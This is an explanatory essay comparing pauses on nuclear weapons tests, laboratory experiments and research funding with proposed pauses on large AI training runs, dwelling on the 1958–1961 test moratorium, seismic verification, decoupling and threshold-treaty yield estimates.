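# What a pause halts: weapons tests, laboratory experiments and research funding compared with AI training runs

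## What a pause can be placed on

A pause is a temporary halt to an activity, by treaty, government order or voluntary promise, usually to give people time to study a danger or agree on lasting rules. Nuclear powers have paused weapons tests, biologists have paused experiments on DNA and on viruses, and since 2023 some researchers and campaigners have called for a pause in developing the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Every pause needs an object, which is the act, activity or payment that it forbids. A promise to stop "dangerous research" has no clear object, so nobody can tell whether anyone has kept it.

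A pause can apply to an event, a kind of experiment or research funding. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped their nuclear test explosions in 1958. Molecular biologists held off from experiments that joined DNA in certain ways in 1974, and in 2012 influenza researchers stopped trying to make H5N1 bird flu spread more easily between mammals. In 2014 the US government withheld funding from research that might make influenza, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous.

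### Detectability, divisibility and reversibility

Detectability is how reliably and how soon an outsider can tell that a forbidden activity is happening or has happened. Nuclear explosions are easy to detect. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes a network of about 300 stations that pick up the acoustic waves and airborne particles from an explosion, which analysts use to work out where it happened. Inspectors of civilian nuclear material had a harder job. Their early system concentrated on plants that governments had declared and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to building a bomb despite the inspections.

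Verification is how one party gains justified confidence that another is keeping an agreement. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) separates unilateral techniques, such as satellite pictures and espionage, from cooperative ones, in which the inspected state helps to prove its own compliance. The parties have less to settle before a pause can begin when outsiders can see more without the inspected state's help.

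Divisibility is how far people can replace what a rule forbids with something smaller or different that serves the same purpose but that the rule does not cover. An export rule for drones, though never a pause, shows how a rule can lose most of its effect without anyone having to break it. In 1987 a group of states agreed to restrict exports of drones able to carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres. Tristan Volpe, a political scientist writing in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (2024), notes that by 2012 the rule covered only 7% of drone systems, because smaller machines had come to dominate the market.

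Reversibility covers both whether anyone can undo a violation and how quickly the halted work could restart. If inspectors find a hidden missile, its owner can still destroy it, but a missile factory that has closed and lost its workforce may take years to reopen. With many laboratory experiments, the violation is harder to undo than the work is to restart. Once researchers know which change to a virus has which effect, that knowledge can't be taken back, and the halted work can start again as soon as somebody takes the samples out of the freezer.

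A drafter will nearly always want violations to be easy to undo. Whether paused work should be quick to restart is less clear. If it can resume quickly, a mistaken pause does little harm and governments will accept a pause more readily, but each party also knows that the others could drop out at short notice, having lost almost nothing by stopping.

The value of late detection also depends on whether the violation can be reversed. Catching a violator during the preparations, during the act or afterwards is worth very different amounts, though discussions of monitoring tend to focus on the share of violations caught. Baker gives several reasons why weak monitoring encourages cheating: parties have less fear of exposure, more reason to cheat first in case somebody else does, and little chance of being stopped once they start. Late but certain detection still makes parties fear exposure, but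 it does nothing to stop an attempt already in progress.

Suppose one monitoring system catches 95% of violations, always a month after they happen, and another catches 60%, always during the preparations. The first is clearly better for hidden missiles, but the second may well be better for an experiment whose result cannot be unlearned, unless the punishment is heavy enough that near-certain exposure deters people from trying. Daley (2026) applies the point to AI in *Proving the Negative*, writing that a monitoring regime "provides information, not a warning" if it finds a prohibited run only after the developer has trained and copied the model.

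### Missile silos and fermenters

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines why states have managed to limit some technologies and failed with others. It covers 24 weapons technologies, split into 29 episodes because some of the technologies changed character over time. Almost all of them have civilian as well as military uses, so dual use alone explains little of the difference. The paper attributes most of it to two variables.

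The first variable is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military use of a technology from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether military and civilian versions come out of the same development process, where and how people deploy them, and how fast a civilian version can be converted into a military one. Slower conversion gives observers more time to notice. The second variable is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When distinguishability is low, inspectors have to get closer. When integration is high, letting them closer is riskier, because an inspector who comes to check one thing will see many others.

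Military and civilian uses of long-range rockets became easier to tell apart while the technology stayed much the same. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. American satellites could already find the main Soviet launch facilities, but the Soviet space programme and military used the same boosters and sites, so a picture of a launch pad did not show which purpose it served. The United States therefore asked for on-site inspections of both kinds of facility, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. Over the following years the Soviet military moved its missiles into hardened underground silos at isolated ranges, while space rockets grew larger, kept their liquid fuel and still flew from well-known pads above ground. By the arms limitation talks of the 1970s, the United States had dropped its demand for inspections.

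Other scholars credit better satellites for that change. In response, Vaynman and Volpe cite a 1971 US intelligence estimate in which analysts could tell the two kinds of rocket apart and attributed the difference to the boosters and launch facilities themselves. Their reading seems fair, though the estimate hardly rules out that sharper images also helped.

Biotechnology is at the other extreme. Daley contrasts the silo with the fermenter, a vessel that may produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. The surrounding plant may also hold valuable commercial processes that have nothing to do with weapons. Volpe writes in an essay for the Nuclear Threat Initiative that work on natural disease outbreaks uses much the same methods for growing and studying pathogens as weapons work, and that US regulators had approved more than 125 genetically engineered drugs by 2000. An inspector looking for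 weapons would have to inspect a whole industry. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons has no verification system, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after joining. Daley adds that later talks on verification also broke down over commercial confidentiality, defensive research and export controls, so the technology made the politics harder but was not the only cause.

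Nuclear fuel shows why a technology's integration into the economy has to be considered separately from how easily its military and civilian uses can be told apart. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and the two uses look alike from outside. Yet most states let international inspectors in. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this to low integration. Nuclear plants have few uses and are separate from the rest of the economy, so inspectors learn little about anything else.

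| | Military use looks different | Military use looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses elsewhere** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: limits, with several ways to check them | Nuclear fuel: limits, with inspectors inside the plants |
| **Many uses elsewhere** | Warships, aircraft, artillery: limits, which states check by intelligence or restricted inspections | Biotechnology since 1953, cyber weapons, anti-satellite weapons: no agreement with working checks |

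Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand corner the "dead zone". Only five of their episodes fall there, which is little evidence for a law of arms control, and they graded the variables themselves. Their accounts of particular negotiations, such as the missile freeze, are more persuasive than the count of episodes.

Vaynman and Volpe ask whether military activity looks different from civilian activity. A pause may forbid something entirely civilian, so their framework has to be adjusted to ask whether the forbidden activity looks different from what remains permitted. The drafters of a pause have some control over this because they decide what it forbids.

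They also predict that efforts to control AI will meet "insurmountable challenges", because military AI systems will look like civilian ones and AI will spread through everything. They base this prediction on the theory, not on a case in the data. Their list leaves out means of production and technologies that only support or enable other weapons, most of which they say would have counted as both hard to distinguish and highly integrated. The prediction also concerns the uses of finished AI systems, not rules about how developers make them.

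### How developers make an AI model

A modern AI model is a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets these weights. In pre-training, the model processes an enormous body of text, often with images and other material, and predicts each next fragment from the ones before it. A program measures the error in its predictions and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After trillions of fragments, the model can write, translate and program to some degree, because these abilities help with prediction.

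Further training follows, much of it by reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, such as solving a math problem or fixing software, and an automatic check or another model scores each attempt. Training then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A training run is a continuous computation, at either stage, that produces a model or substantially improves one. Before a large run, developers do many smaller experiments. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who calls such experiments essential before a company commits to a long and expensive pre-training run.

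The finished weights are a file, and anyone who holds the file can copy it. Using the model, for instance to answer a question, is called inference, and it doesn't change the weights. The boundary between making a model and using it is not sharp, since reinforcement learning also involves running the model many times. Daley also notes that letting a finished model reason for longer can add new capabilities without a new training run.

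All of this arithmetic happens on specialised chips. Developers connect tens or hundreds of thousands of them in data centres, which are large buildings equipped with extensive power and cooling. They use the same chips for research, training and inference, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers use for all three combined. Harack and colleagues regard chips as the easiest ingredient of AI to control verifiably, because they are physical objects, unlike the other main ingredients, data and algorithms.

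The usual measure of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations in it. One such operation is a FLOP. For pre-training, a common rule of thumb is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the total in FLOP, N is the number of weights that the model uses on each fragment of text, and D is the number of fragments. The six comes from roughly two operations per weight to make a prediction and four more to work out the correction. A hypothetical model that used one trillion weights on each of 50 trillion fragments would need about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. A rule that applies only above a certain total is a compute threshold.

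### The largest runs in late 2026

The largest training runs with published estimates used around 10^27 FLOP. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, reports that The New York Times put the training of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly that number of calculations, against 18 quintillion (1.8 × 10^19) for the company's first GPT model in 2018, an increase of about fifty million times in eight years. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of models, puts the largest known run lower, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 4. Companies seldom publish these totals, so it is unsurprising that outside estimates differ by a factor of two. Unreleased models may well have used more.

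A training run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy the entire data centre that Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, one of the largest, for about six weeks. According to Epoch AI, the site has computing power equal to roughly 700,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and a capital cost of $35 billion. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at a precision common in training. The six-week figure is based on a run achieving 40% of that speed, which is a reasonable working assumption.

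The duration of a run limits how long anyone has to catch it in progress. Epoch AI expects, for economic reasons, that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. Meanwhile, the time needed for a run of a given size keeps falling. OpenAI took 90 to 100 days to train the original GPT-4. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by December 2025 a single Microsoft data centre in Atlanta could do 23 runs of that size in a month, or one about every 31 hours. An inspector who came once a month and saw only what was running that day would have had about three chances to catch the original run, but would probably miss a repeat of it in Atlanta.

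Fixed compute thresholds also become outdated. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continues, a threshold set at the size of today's largest run would be about a fifth of the size of the largest run a year later. The first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch AI projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

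## The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The halt in nuclear testing between 1958 and 1961 is the clearest case of a pause that stops events. A test explosion happens in one place, ends almost at once and sends signals a long way. Even so, the governments that stopped testing spent most of the pause arguing about which explosions they could detect, and they never settled the question for underground tests.

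Fear of fallout, the radioactive dust that nuclear explosions scatter, led to calls for a test ban. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, killing one man and making several others seriously ill. On 31 March 1958, nine days after finishing a very large series of tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same. The Americans were weeks away from starting their own series, and President Eisenhower dismissed the announcement as a gimmick, but he then proposed that scientists from both sides study whether a ban could be policed. On 22 August, the day after the scientists finished, he offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October.

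All three powers used the ten weeks between the moratorium's announcement and its start to run extensive series of tests, Richards and Zavales (1996) recount in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, a history of early efforts to monitor a comprehensive test ban treaty. The Soviet Union carried out two more tests in November before joining the halt, according to Thorn and Westervelt (1987) in *Hydronuclear Experiments*, a report from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory.

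No treaty required the moratorium, and each government made its own promise. Eisenhower extended the American one to the end of 1959 and then let it expire, promising only to announce any new tests in advance. The Soviet Union had said it would refrain from testing for as long as the West did. According to the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*, no moratorium was formally in effect by August 1961, although both sides were still refraining from tests. France, which had made no promise, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

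### Air waves, radio signals, debris and tremors

The scientists met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958, at what became known as the Conference of Experts. One side came from four Western countries and the other from the Soviet Union and three of its allies. *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Scoville's account for American intelligence officers, describes what the two sides agreed about each signal an explosion produces.

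An explosion in the air sends out a pressure wave that sensitive instruments can record far away. The experts thought that enough listening posts could locate a one-kiloton explosion at any height up to at least 30 kilometres. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT; the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima released about 15 kilotons.) Sound carries even better in the sea, where instruments can pick up small explosions 10,000 kilometres away. Meteors and volcanic eruptions occasionally make similar waves, so the experts wanted a second signal to confirm the first.

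An explosion on or above the ground also releases gamma rays, which produce a burst of radio waves. This signal arrives almost instantly and gives an accurate position, but beyond about 1,000 kilometres it is hard to tell from lightning.

Radioactive debris takes longer to detect than other signals but is much more specific evidence of a nuclear explosion. Ground posts 2,000 to 3,000 kilometres apart would collect fallout from a one-kiloton air explosion five to twenty days later. If other signals had already suggested a location, an aircraft could collect a better sample within two to five days. The experts expected this method to improve the longer the halt lasted, presumably because the air would hold less debris from old tests.

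A deep underground explosion produces almost none of these signals. Brown and Bethe explained in *Concealment and Detection of Nuclear Tests Underground* that a fully contained explosion gives no radio signal and releases no radioactivity into the air, and that any sound is too muffled to recognise even a few hundred miles away. Underground testing turned out to be the best way to hide a test, but American weapons scientists had developed it to get rid of fallout, partly because waiting for safe winds had delayed their tests by up to three weeks.

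The remaining sign of an underground explosion is its tremor. Seismographs record it, but they also record earthquakes, and the two are difficult to tell apart. In 1958 the experts accepted only one way to do so, which was to check whether the ground first moved up or down. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slip past each other, pushing in some directions and pulling in others, so the ground at some stations should first move down. The experts wanted at least five stations to record a clear first movement from each event.

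### One explosion's worth of evidence

The need to recognise underground tests determined the size of the monitoring system. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events as strong as a one-kiloton explosion would take about 650 stations worldwide. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 posts, plus the earthquake stations that countries already had. Western scientists objected that a host government could swap a few wires in one of its own stations so that the upward jolt of an explosion was recorded as a downward one.

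The head of the British delegation, William Penney, proposed a compromise that both sides accepted, with 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten ships. Between 15 and 20 of the posts would be in the Soviet Union, each with about 30 specialists. The system would identify at least 90% of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. Scoville notes that the posts would also detect one-kiloton underground explosions, but could distinguish only a small percentage of them from earthquakes.

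Some events would therefore remain unexplained each year. The Soviet scientists expected about 20 of five kilotons or more, and the Americans expected about 100. Inspectors would have to search the area for recently used mine shafts, tunnels or traces of equipment, and if suspicion was strong enough they might drill hundreds of feet for a radioactive sample. The Soviet delegates accepted inspection in principle, which Scoville considered perhaps their most important concession, but the conference did not settle who would order an inspection. Western governments wanted one after every suspicious event, while the Soviet Union wanted a separate decision each time, with a veto.

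All the data on underground nuclear explosions came from a single test, Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton device that the United States fired inside a Nevada mountain on 19 September 1957. It was the first nuclear explosion to be fully contained underground. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, first announced that instruments had detected Rainier no more than 400 kilometres away. After protests from scientists who knew this was wrong, it changed the figure to 3,700 kilometres, based on a recording in Alaska. That recording was of limited use, because it contained many other signals of about the same size on the same day. Worldwide, around ten earthquakes a day produce waves comparable to Rainier's.

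The American scientists at Geneva said that one test was too little to extrapolate from, while the Soviet scientists were content to fill the gap with theory and data from TNT explosions. Both sides then signed a report that gave a numerical estimate, which stood for about four months. Their decision was understandable, because there would have been no negotiations without a number.

### Hardtack II

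In the rush before the moratorium began, the United States fired several more underground tests in Nevada as part of a series called Hardtack II. In January 1959 its negotiators told their Soviet counterparts that, based on recordings of the tests, an explosion of a given size seemed to produce a weaker tremor than the experts had assumed. Because small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, an explosion could be confused with many more of them, perhaps ten to fifteen times as many as previously estimated. The first movement of the ground was also harder to distinguish from background noise. The Americans now estimated that the monitoring system could not reliably identify explosions below about 20 kilotons unless it had many more stations.

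Carl Romney, a seismologist for the US Air Force, told Congress that an estimated 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. The Geneva experts had expected 20 to 100.

Soviet diplomats refused for months to discuss the new data. Barth shows from the transcripts, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, that when the scientists met again in November 1959, they disagreed about almost everything. The Soviet side argued that the American seismographs were not the model agreed in 1958. It also wanted to leave out readings from stations between about 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the explosion, where the structure of the Earth's interior weakens the waves. The Americans insisted on using every reading. The two sides therefore reached different formulas for the strength of the tremor from a given explosion, and different estimates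 of the monitors' workload. The Americans calculated that 25,000 earthquakes a year were stronger than a one-kiloton explosion, while the Soviet side calculated 3,000.

Barth found that the scientists divided by nationality without exception, even though the American team included both supporters and opponents of a test ban. He saw no sign in the records that either side was arguing in bad faith. The data were sparse enough to support either side's reading, and each delegation read them in the way that suited its government.

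### Decoupling

A second American finding did more damage. In 1958 the physicist Edward Teller, who opposed a ban, suggested that scientists at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, look for ways to conceal an underground test. In March 1959 Albert Latter and three colleagues published one such method, called decoupling, in which a violator would set off the bomb in the middle of a very large cavity.

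In an ordinary underground test, rock closely surrounds the bomb. The explosion crushes the nearest rock and permanently pushes the rest outwards; 110 metres from the Rainier explosion, the ground moved 15 centimetres. This movement sends strong, slow waves to distant stations. In a large cavity, the energy spreads through the whole space before it pushes on the rock, so the pressure on the wall is much lower. If the pressure is low enough, the wall flexes and springs back without breaking, and distant stations receive a far weaker signal. Enlarging the cavity beyond that point does not weaken the signal further.

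The RAND scientists calculated that a cavity could weaken the signal by a factor of 300. A network that could normally detect explosions down to five kilotons could then miss one of 1.5 megatons, if the tester could dig a large enough cavity.

The main obstacle to hiding a test underground was the size of the hole. In March 1959, *Memorandum From Berkner to Killian* gave the president's science adviser the estimates of a scientific panel. The panel assumed that the rock could take a pressure of 50 atmospheres. Each kiloton would then need 150,000 cubic metres of space, so a five-kiloton test would need a sphere more than 110 metres across. One method, which the panel had examined only briefly, was to wash out an underground salt deposit with water. On an urgent schedule, a cavity for about seven kilotons would take six months to a year and cost $4 million to $7 million. In *Scientific Aspects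 of the Nuclear Test Ban*, Frank Press, a seismologist in the American delegation, gave estimates that were more discouraging for a violator. A five-kiloton test would take about two years of work, and a hole would cost $5 million to $20 million. Press added that the project would need many workers and machines and could be difficult to hide from intelligence agents.

Berkner's panel would say only that a cavity could weaken the signal "by a factor of ten or more". It did not know how much pressure rock could take before cracking. The theory also predicted a tremor about 30 times weaker than explosions in the open air had actually caused, which the panel called a paradox.

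Experiments soon supported the idea that a large underground hole could weaken the signal from an explosion. In Project Cowboy, American scientists set off chemical charges of 20 to 2,000 pounds in two spherical holes in salt, 12 and 30 feet across, and compared them with charges packed tightly in salt. Latter (1960), in *Concealment of Underground Explosions*, reported that a large enough hole weakened the signal about 120 times. He still preferred the figure of 300 for comparisons with tests like Rainier, because the volcanic rock in Nevada seemed to transmit a stronger signal than salt. Surprisingly, a hole much too small for its charge also weakened the signal. A 1,000-pound charge in the smaller hole put about 15 times too much pressure on the wall, yet the signal was 30 times weaker than normal, and the hole survived for another shot. Latter concluded that a violator could hide a 20-kiloton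 test in a cavity of a size that already existed.

Nobody had tried decoupling with a nuclear bomb, and the one serious attempt to prepare for it went badly. In September 1962 American engineers planned a cavity for a nuclear shot of just 100 tons, which they expected to take a year and $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that and had not started building it, even though they were working in their own country and had nothing to hide. Richards and Zavales judge that decoupling has proved much less practical than people thought in 1963.

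Even if decoupling muffles an explosion, preparing the site takes months or years of digging, which the other side can look for before the test. The other side could also place monitoring stations closer together. Hans Bethe, who supported a ban but helped present the decoupling theory to the Soviet delegation, proposed unmanned stations a few hundred kilometres apart, close enough to pick up muffled shots. This would have put more foreign equipment on Soviet soil.

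Bethe later wrote that the Soviet scientists seemed stunned that the Americans thought them capable of cheating on such a scale. The Soviet government asked why a country that wanted an agreement would spend money on finding ways around it. When the two sides planned joint research in 1960, the Soviet scientists refused to include any decoupling tests because they considered it immoral to look for better ways to hide explosions. Press replied that without such tests there would always be "a cloud of uncertainty" over a treaty. He was surely right that ignorance would not solve the problem, but Soviet suspicion is also understandable, since Teller had prompted the research.

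### What the laboratories went on doing

The moratorium stopped test explosions but allowed almost all other weapons work to continue. Eisenhower said publicly in December 1959 that the United States would continue weapons research, development and "laboratory-type experiments". Thorn and Westervelt write that when the moratorium began, there was no discussion of how small an explosion had to be before it stopped counting as a test.

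Fear of an accidental nuclear explosion made a decision necessary. A nuclear weapon contains ordinary high explosive, and its designers have to make sure that a crash or fire that sets this off won't cause a nuclear explosion. In June 1959 two Los Alamos scientists who were reanalysing old test data warned that several weapons in the stockpile, or about to enter it, might fail this requirement. Four types that had entered service in 1958 were in doubt. The military halted some production and tightened its handling rules. Redesigning the weapons seemed to require nuclear tests, which the moratorium ruled out.

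Los Alamos proposed what it called hydronuclear experiments, which combined high explosive with far too little uranium or plutonium for a nuclear explosion in the usual sense. The laboratory's director, Norris Bradbury, wanted to be sure President Eisenhower understood exactly what he was approving. Eisenhower approved the programme on the condition that no experiment would release nuclear energy equal to more than a pound of high explosive. At the end of December 1959, Washington told Bradbury that such an experiment was "not a nuclear weapon test".

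The first experiment took place on 12 January 1960. By the time the programme ended in 1961, Los Alamos had carried out 35, at depths of 50 to 100 feet, and the Livermore laboratory a smaller number in Nevada. Most released nuclear energy equivalent to at most a hundredth of a pound of TNT, and some released none. The largest, in June 1961, released the equivalent of four-tenths of a pound, about 25 million times less than the five-kiloton limit that the Geneva experts had set for a worldwide network. Outsiders learned of the experiments only in 1976, from the memoirs of Eisenhower's science adviser George Kistiakowsky. Scoville, by then a well-known opponent of testing, agreed that they had not been bomb tests "because there was no nuclear yield", although some had produced a little.

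Some nuclear experiments are therefore too small for distant instruments to detect, and a government that wants to keep a promise not to test has to decide for itself which of them count as tests. These experiments were a poor substitute for full-scale tests. Thorn and Westervelt say that hydronuclear experiments could contribute "essentially nothing" to new designs of the main type then in use. The experiments could identify unsafe weapons, but could not show that a corrected version would still work. Luckily, Los Alamos had tested a safer version of one important weapon at full power before the moratorium and could fit it to the stockpile, but the fix for another weapon had to wait until testing resumed. Thorn and Westervelt, who worked for a laboratory with an interest in testing, conclude that a moratorium is dangerous for a country that depends on nuclear weapons. But their account also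 supports the conclusion that halting full-scale tests can have a real effect even while tiny experiments continue.

The halt did block some research that might have helped to end the dispute. By 1960 the United States was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on improving seismology, under a programme called Vela, but it had data from very few underground explosions, all of them in one kind of Nevada rock. To learn how to monitor a pause on testing, scientists wanted to fire nuclear devices elsewhere and see how the signals varied. The Soviet Union demanded the right to look inside the devices, in case the Americans used the research as a cover for weapons tests. It had some reason to worry, since the Defense Department was planning to add studies of weapons effects to the seismic shots. The two sides did not agree on safeguards, and the explosions did not take place.

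### The Soviet resumption

On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it did so within two days. In the next 60 days it carried out 30 tests in the atmosphere, with a greater total yield than all previous tests together. One of them, on 30 October, released about 58 megatons and remains the largest man-made explosion. The Soviet government blamed its return to testing on the French tests and the crisis over Berlin.

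Western governments easily detected these explosions, but they had missed the preparations, which must have been going on for some time, and the announcement took them completely by surprise. A panel under Bethe later concluded that Soviet scientists had done much of the preliminary research during the moratorium. Neither the preparations nor the research broke the terms of the halt, which covered only explosions. The arguments about earthquakes and salt caverns had concerned secret testing, but the Soviet Union ended the pause openly, with the most conspicuous tests in history. Scoville had predicted in 1958 that it would sooner abandon a moratorium openly than risk being caught cheating.

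The United States restarted more slowly. Its laboratories had not been able to buy cable for tests, because the purchase might have suggested that the Americans meant to break the moratorium. President Kennedy ordered an immediate response, and the first American test took place on 15 September. That test and the next ones were small and underground, and the National Academies describe them as essentially a political reaction. Full-scale testing in the atmosphere did not begin until 26 April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet series began.

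Resuming tests depended on people as much as on equipment. Thorn and Westervelt recall that when the safety problem appeared in 1959, less than a year into the moratorium, much of Los Alamos's testing staff had already moved to other work. The hydronuclear programme brought back some of that skill, which later helped the laboratory resume underground tests. The side that had taken the halt more literally therefore needed months to catch up when the other, which had quietly stayed ready, chose to restart.

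In the spring of 1962, American negotiators proposed that heads of government regularly declare that they were not preparing to test, and that each side be able to inspect the other's known test sites. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, along with every other form of inspection on its territory.

### Three inspections or seven

The United States and the Soviet Union tested so much in 1962 that it remains the year with the most nuclear explosions. The Cuban missile crisis that October made both leaders more willing to compromise, and the remaining dispute over a complete ban narrowed to how many visits a year foreign inspectors could make to the sites of unexplained tremors in the Soviet Union.

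The United States asked for about 20 on-site inspections a year in 1960, between 12 and 20 in 1961, 8 to 10 in late 1962 and finally seven. The Soviet Union offered three in 1961, none for most of 1962, and then two or three again. Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, trace the last offer partly to a misunderstanding. In the autumn of 1962, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, told a Soviet scientist that Washington could probably reduce its number if Moscow accepted a small one. Khrushchev apparently took this and a similar conversation with the American negotiator Arthur Dean to mean that three would be enough, and persuaded his ministers to agree. When the Americans asked for more, he told Western visitors that he had no political credit left. Kennedy faced opposition from the military, the weapons laboratories and Congress. Some participants thought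 five was the natural compromise, but neither leader felt secure enough to suggest it.

The value of seven inspections a year over three depended on how many seismic events remained unexplained. In August 1962 Dean estimated that there were 50 to 75 a year in the Soviet Union. If inspectors had chosen among them at random, a secret test would have had a 9 to 14% chance of being inspected with seven visits, and a 4 to 6% chance with three. Inspectors would have picked the most suspicious cases, so the real odds were better, though they might still have arrived and found nothing. For larger events, of the size that American proposals had covered until early 1962, the estimate was only 10 to 15 a year, so three inspections would have reached 20 to 30% of them. Better seismographs, by reducing the number of unexplained events, could therefore have increased confidence more than four extra visits.

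Besides the inspection quota, the two sides disagreed about the number of automatic seismic stations and what inspectors could do once they arrived. The National Academies doubt that anyone can say whether the two sides would have settled those details even after a political decision on the quota. On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of three inspections, saying that the West would use them for spying, and proposed to ban only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

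Negotiators in Moscow wrote the Limited Test Ban Treaty in ten days. They initialled it on 25 July, and ministers signed it on 5 August. The treaty has no inspectors, control posts or international organisation, because each side expected to detect forbidden tests with its own instruments. Eisenhower had proposed a similar ban in April 1959, limited to tests that the parties could police, but Khrushchev had rejected it. Underground tests stayed legal as long as their radioactive debris did not cross the testing country's borders. Without that condition, a government could have covered a device on the surface with a little earth and claimed that the test was underground.

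The parties left underground tests out of the treaty because they couldn't agree on how to verify a ban, and also because enough people were content with a treaty that banned the tests whose fallout had alarmed the public. The American military much preferred a partial ban to a full one, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported this one only after Kennedy promised an extensive underground programme, well-maintained laboratories, better monitoring and the ability to resume atmospheric tests promptly. The last condition reflected the shock of the Soviet Union's return to testing in 1961. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. Fallout dropped sharply, but weapons development continued largely unhindered.

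Seismologists also learned from those tests how wrong the 1959 estimates had been. Reading the ground's first movement proved very unreliable, but by 1963 researchers were finding a better method, comparing the waves that travel along the Earth's surface with those that travel through its interior. The surface waves are relatively much stronger in earthquakes than in explosions. Romney had told Congress to expect 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China that seismologists could not tell from a five-kiloton explosion, but by the early 1970s the number was approximately zero.

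Richards and Zavales conclude that seismology was considerably better than the negotiators believed, and that by the late 1960s it met the standard the United States had wanted in 1963, even though the Geneva network was never built. Based on comparisons with other networks, including the one that monitors today's treaty, they estimate that the Geneva network would have been about ten times as sensitive as that standard required. This is hindsight, and some evidence at the time pointed the other way. When the United States fired a three-kiloton device in New Mexico in December 1961, its true depth was about 350 metres, but analysts estimated about 130 kilometres, which would have classed it as an earthquake.

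Better estimates in 1959 would have weakened the American case for a large quota of inspections. But an agreement would still have required Khrushchev to admit some inspectors or Kennedy to accept none, and the weapons laboratories would still have wanted to test.

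## Yield limits, the zero-yield ban and the disputed event of June 2020

The 1963 treaty left underground tests legal. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited their size, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. To check compliance with a size limit, the parties have to measure explosions that everyone agrees took place, whereas under a complete ban they may have to decide whether a faint tremor was a nuclear explosion.

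### Measuring a 150-kiloton explosion

The 1974 treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to test weapons underground with yields of up to 150 kilotons, ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Either side could easily detect a test near that limit from another continent. Designers cannot predict a weapon's yield exactly, so the two governments agreed to overlook one or two slight, accidental breaches a year.

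Analysts had to work out the yield of a foreign test from its magnitude, a measure of the strength of its seismic waves. The scale is logarithmic, so waves ten times as large add one unit. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give this formula for nuclear tests at the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan:

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log10(yield in kilotons)

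For well-contained tests below the water table in Nevada, the formula is

magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 × log10(yield in kilotons)

The rock deep beneath Nevada is hotter than the rock beneath Kazakhstan and absorbs more of the energy of seismic waves on their way to distant stations, so the same bomb registered up to half a magnitude unit higher in Kazakhstan. A test at the legal limit of 150 kilotons at Semipalatinsk, the test site in Kazakhstan, would have a magnitude of about 6.1. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to it would get about 470 kilotons, three times the limit.

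American scientists knew the yields of their own tests but not of Soviet ones. To estimate Soviet yields, they corrected for the difference between the two countries' test sites, but they disagreed about how large the correction should be. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probably breaking the limit several times, and the treaty remained in "Senate limbo", as Michael Krepon puts it in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*. The treaty offered a way to settle the matter, because it required each side to give the other the yields and locations of two past tests in each testing area. But this exchange would take place only on ratification, and the United States was unwilling to ratify a limit it could not check.

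The difference between the two regions had caused an argument as early as 1960. Soviet negotiators reported that 660 tons of chemical explosive, fired underground in Central Asia, had shaken the ground as much as a five-kiloton nuclear explosion would under the conditions of the American Rainier test. Albert Latter, who had helped invent decoupling, refused to believe this without more details. Khalturin and colleagues consider the Soviet report understandable given what seismologists now know about the two regions. By their formulas, both explosions could have a magnitude of about 4.5.

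In August and September 1988 each government let the other's scientists measure a nuclear test at its own main site. For the American method, technicians lowered a cable into a hole a few metres from the bomb. As the shock wave crushed the cable, instruments recorded how fast it got shorter. A larger explosion drives a faster shock wave, so scientists could calculate the yield from the speed. Distant seismographs recorded the same explosions, which gave seismologists a test of known yield at each site.

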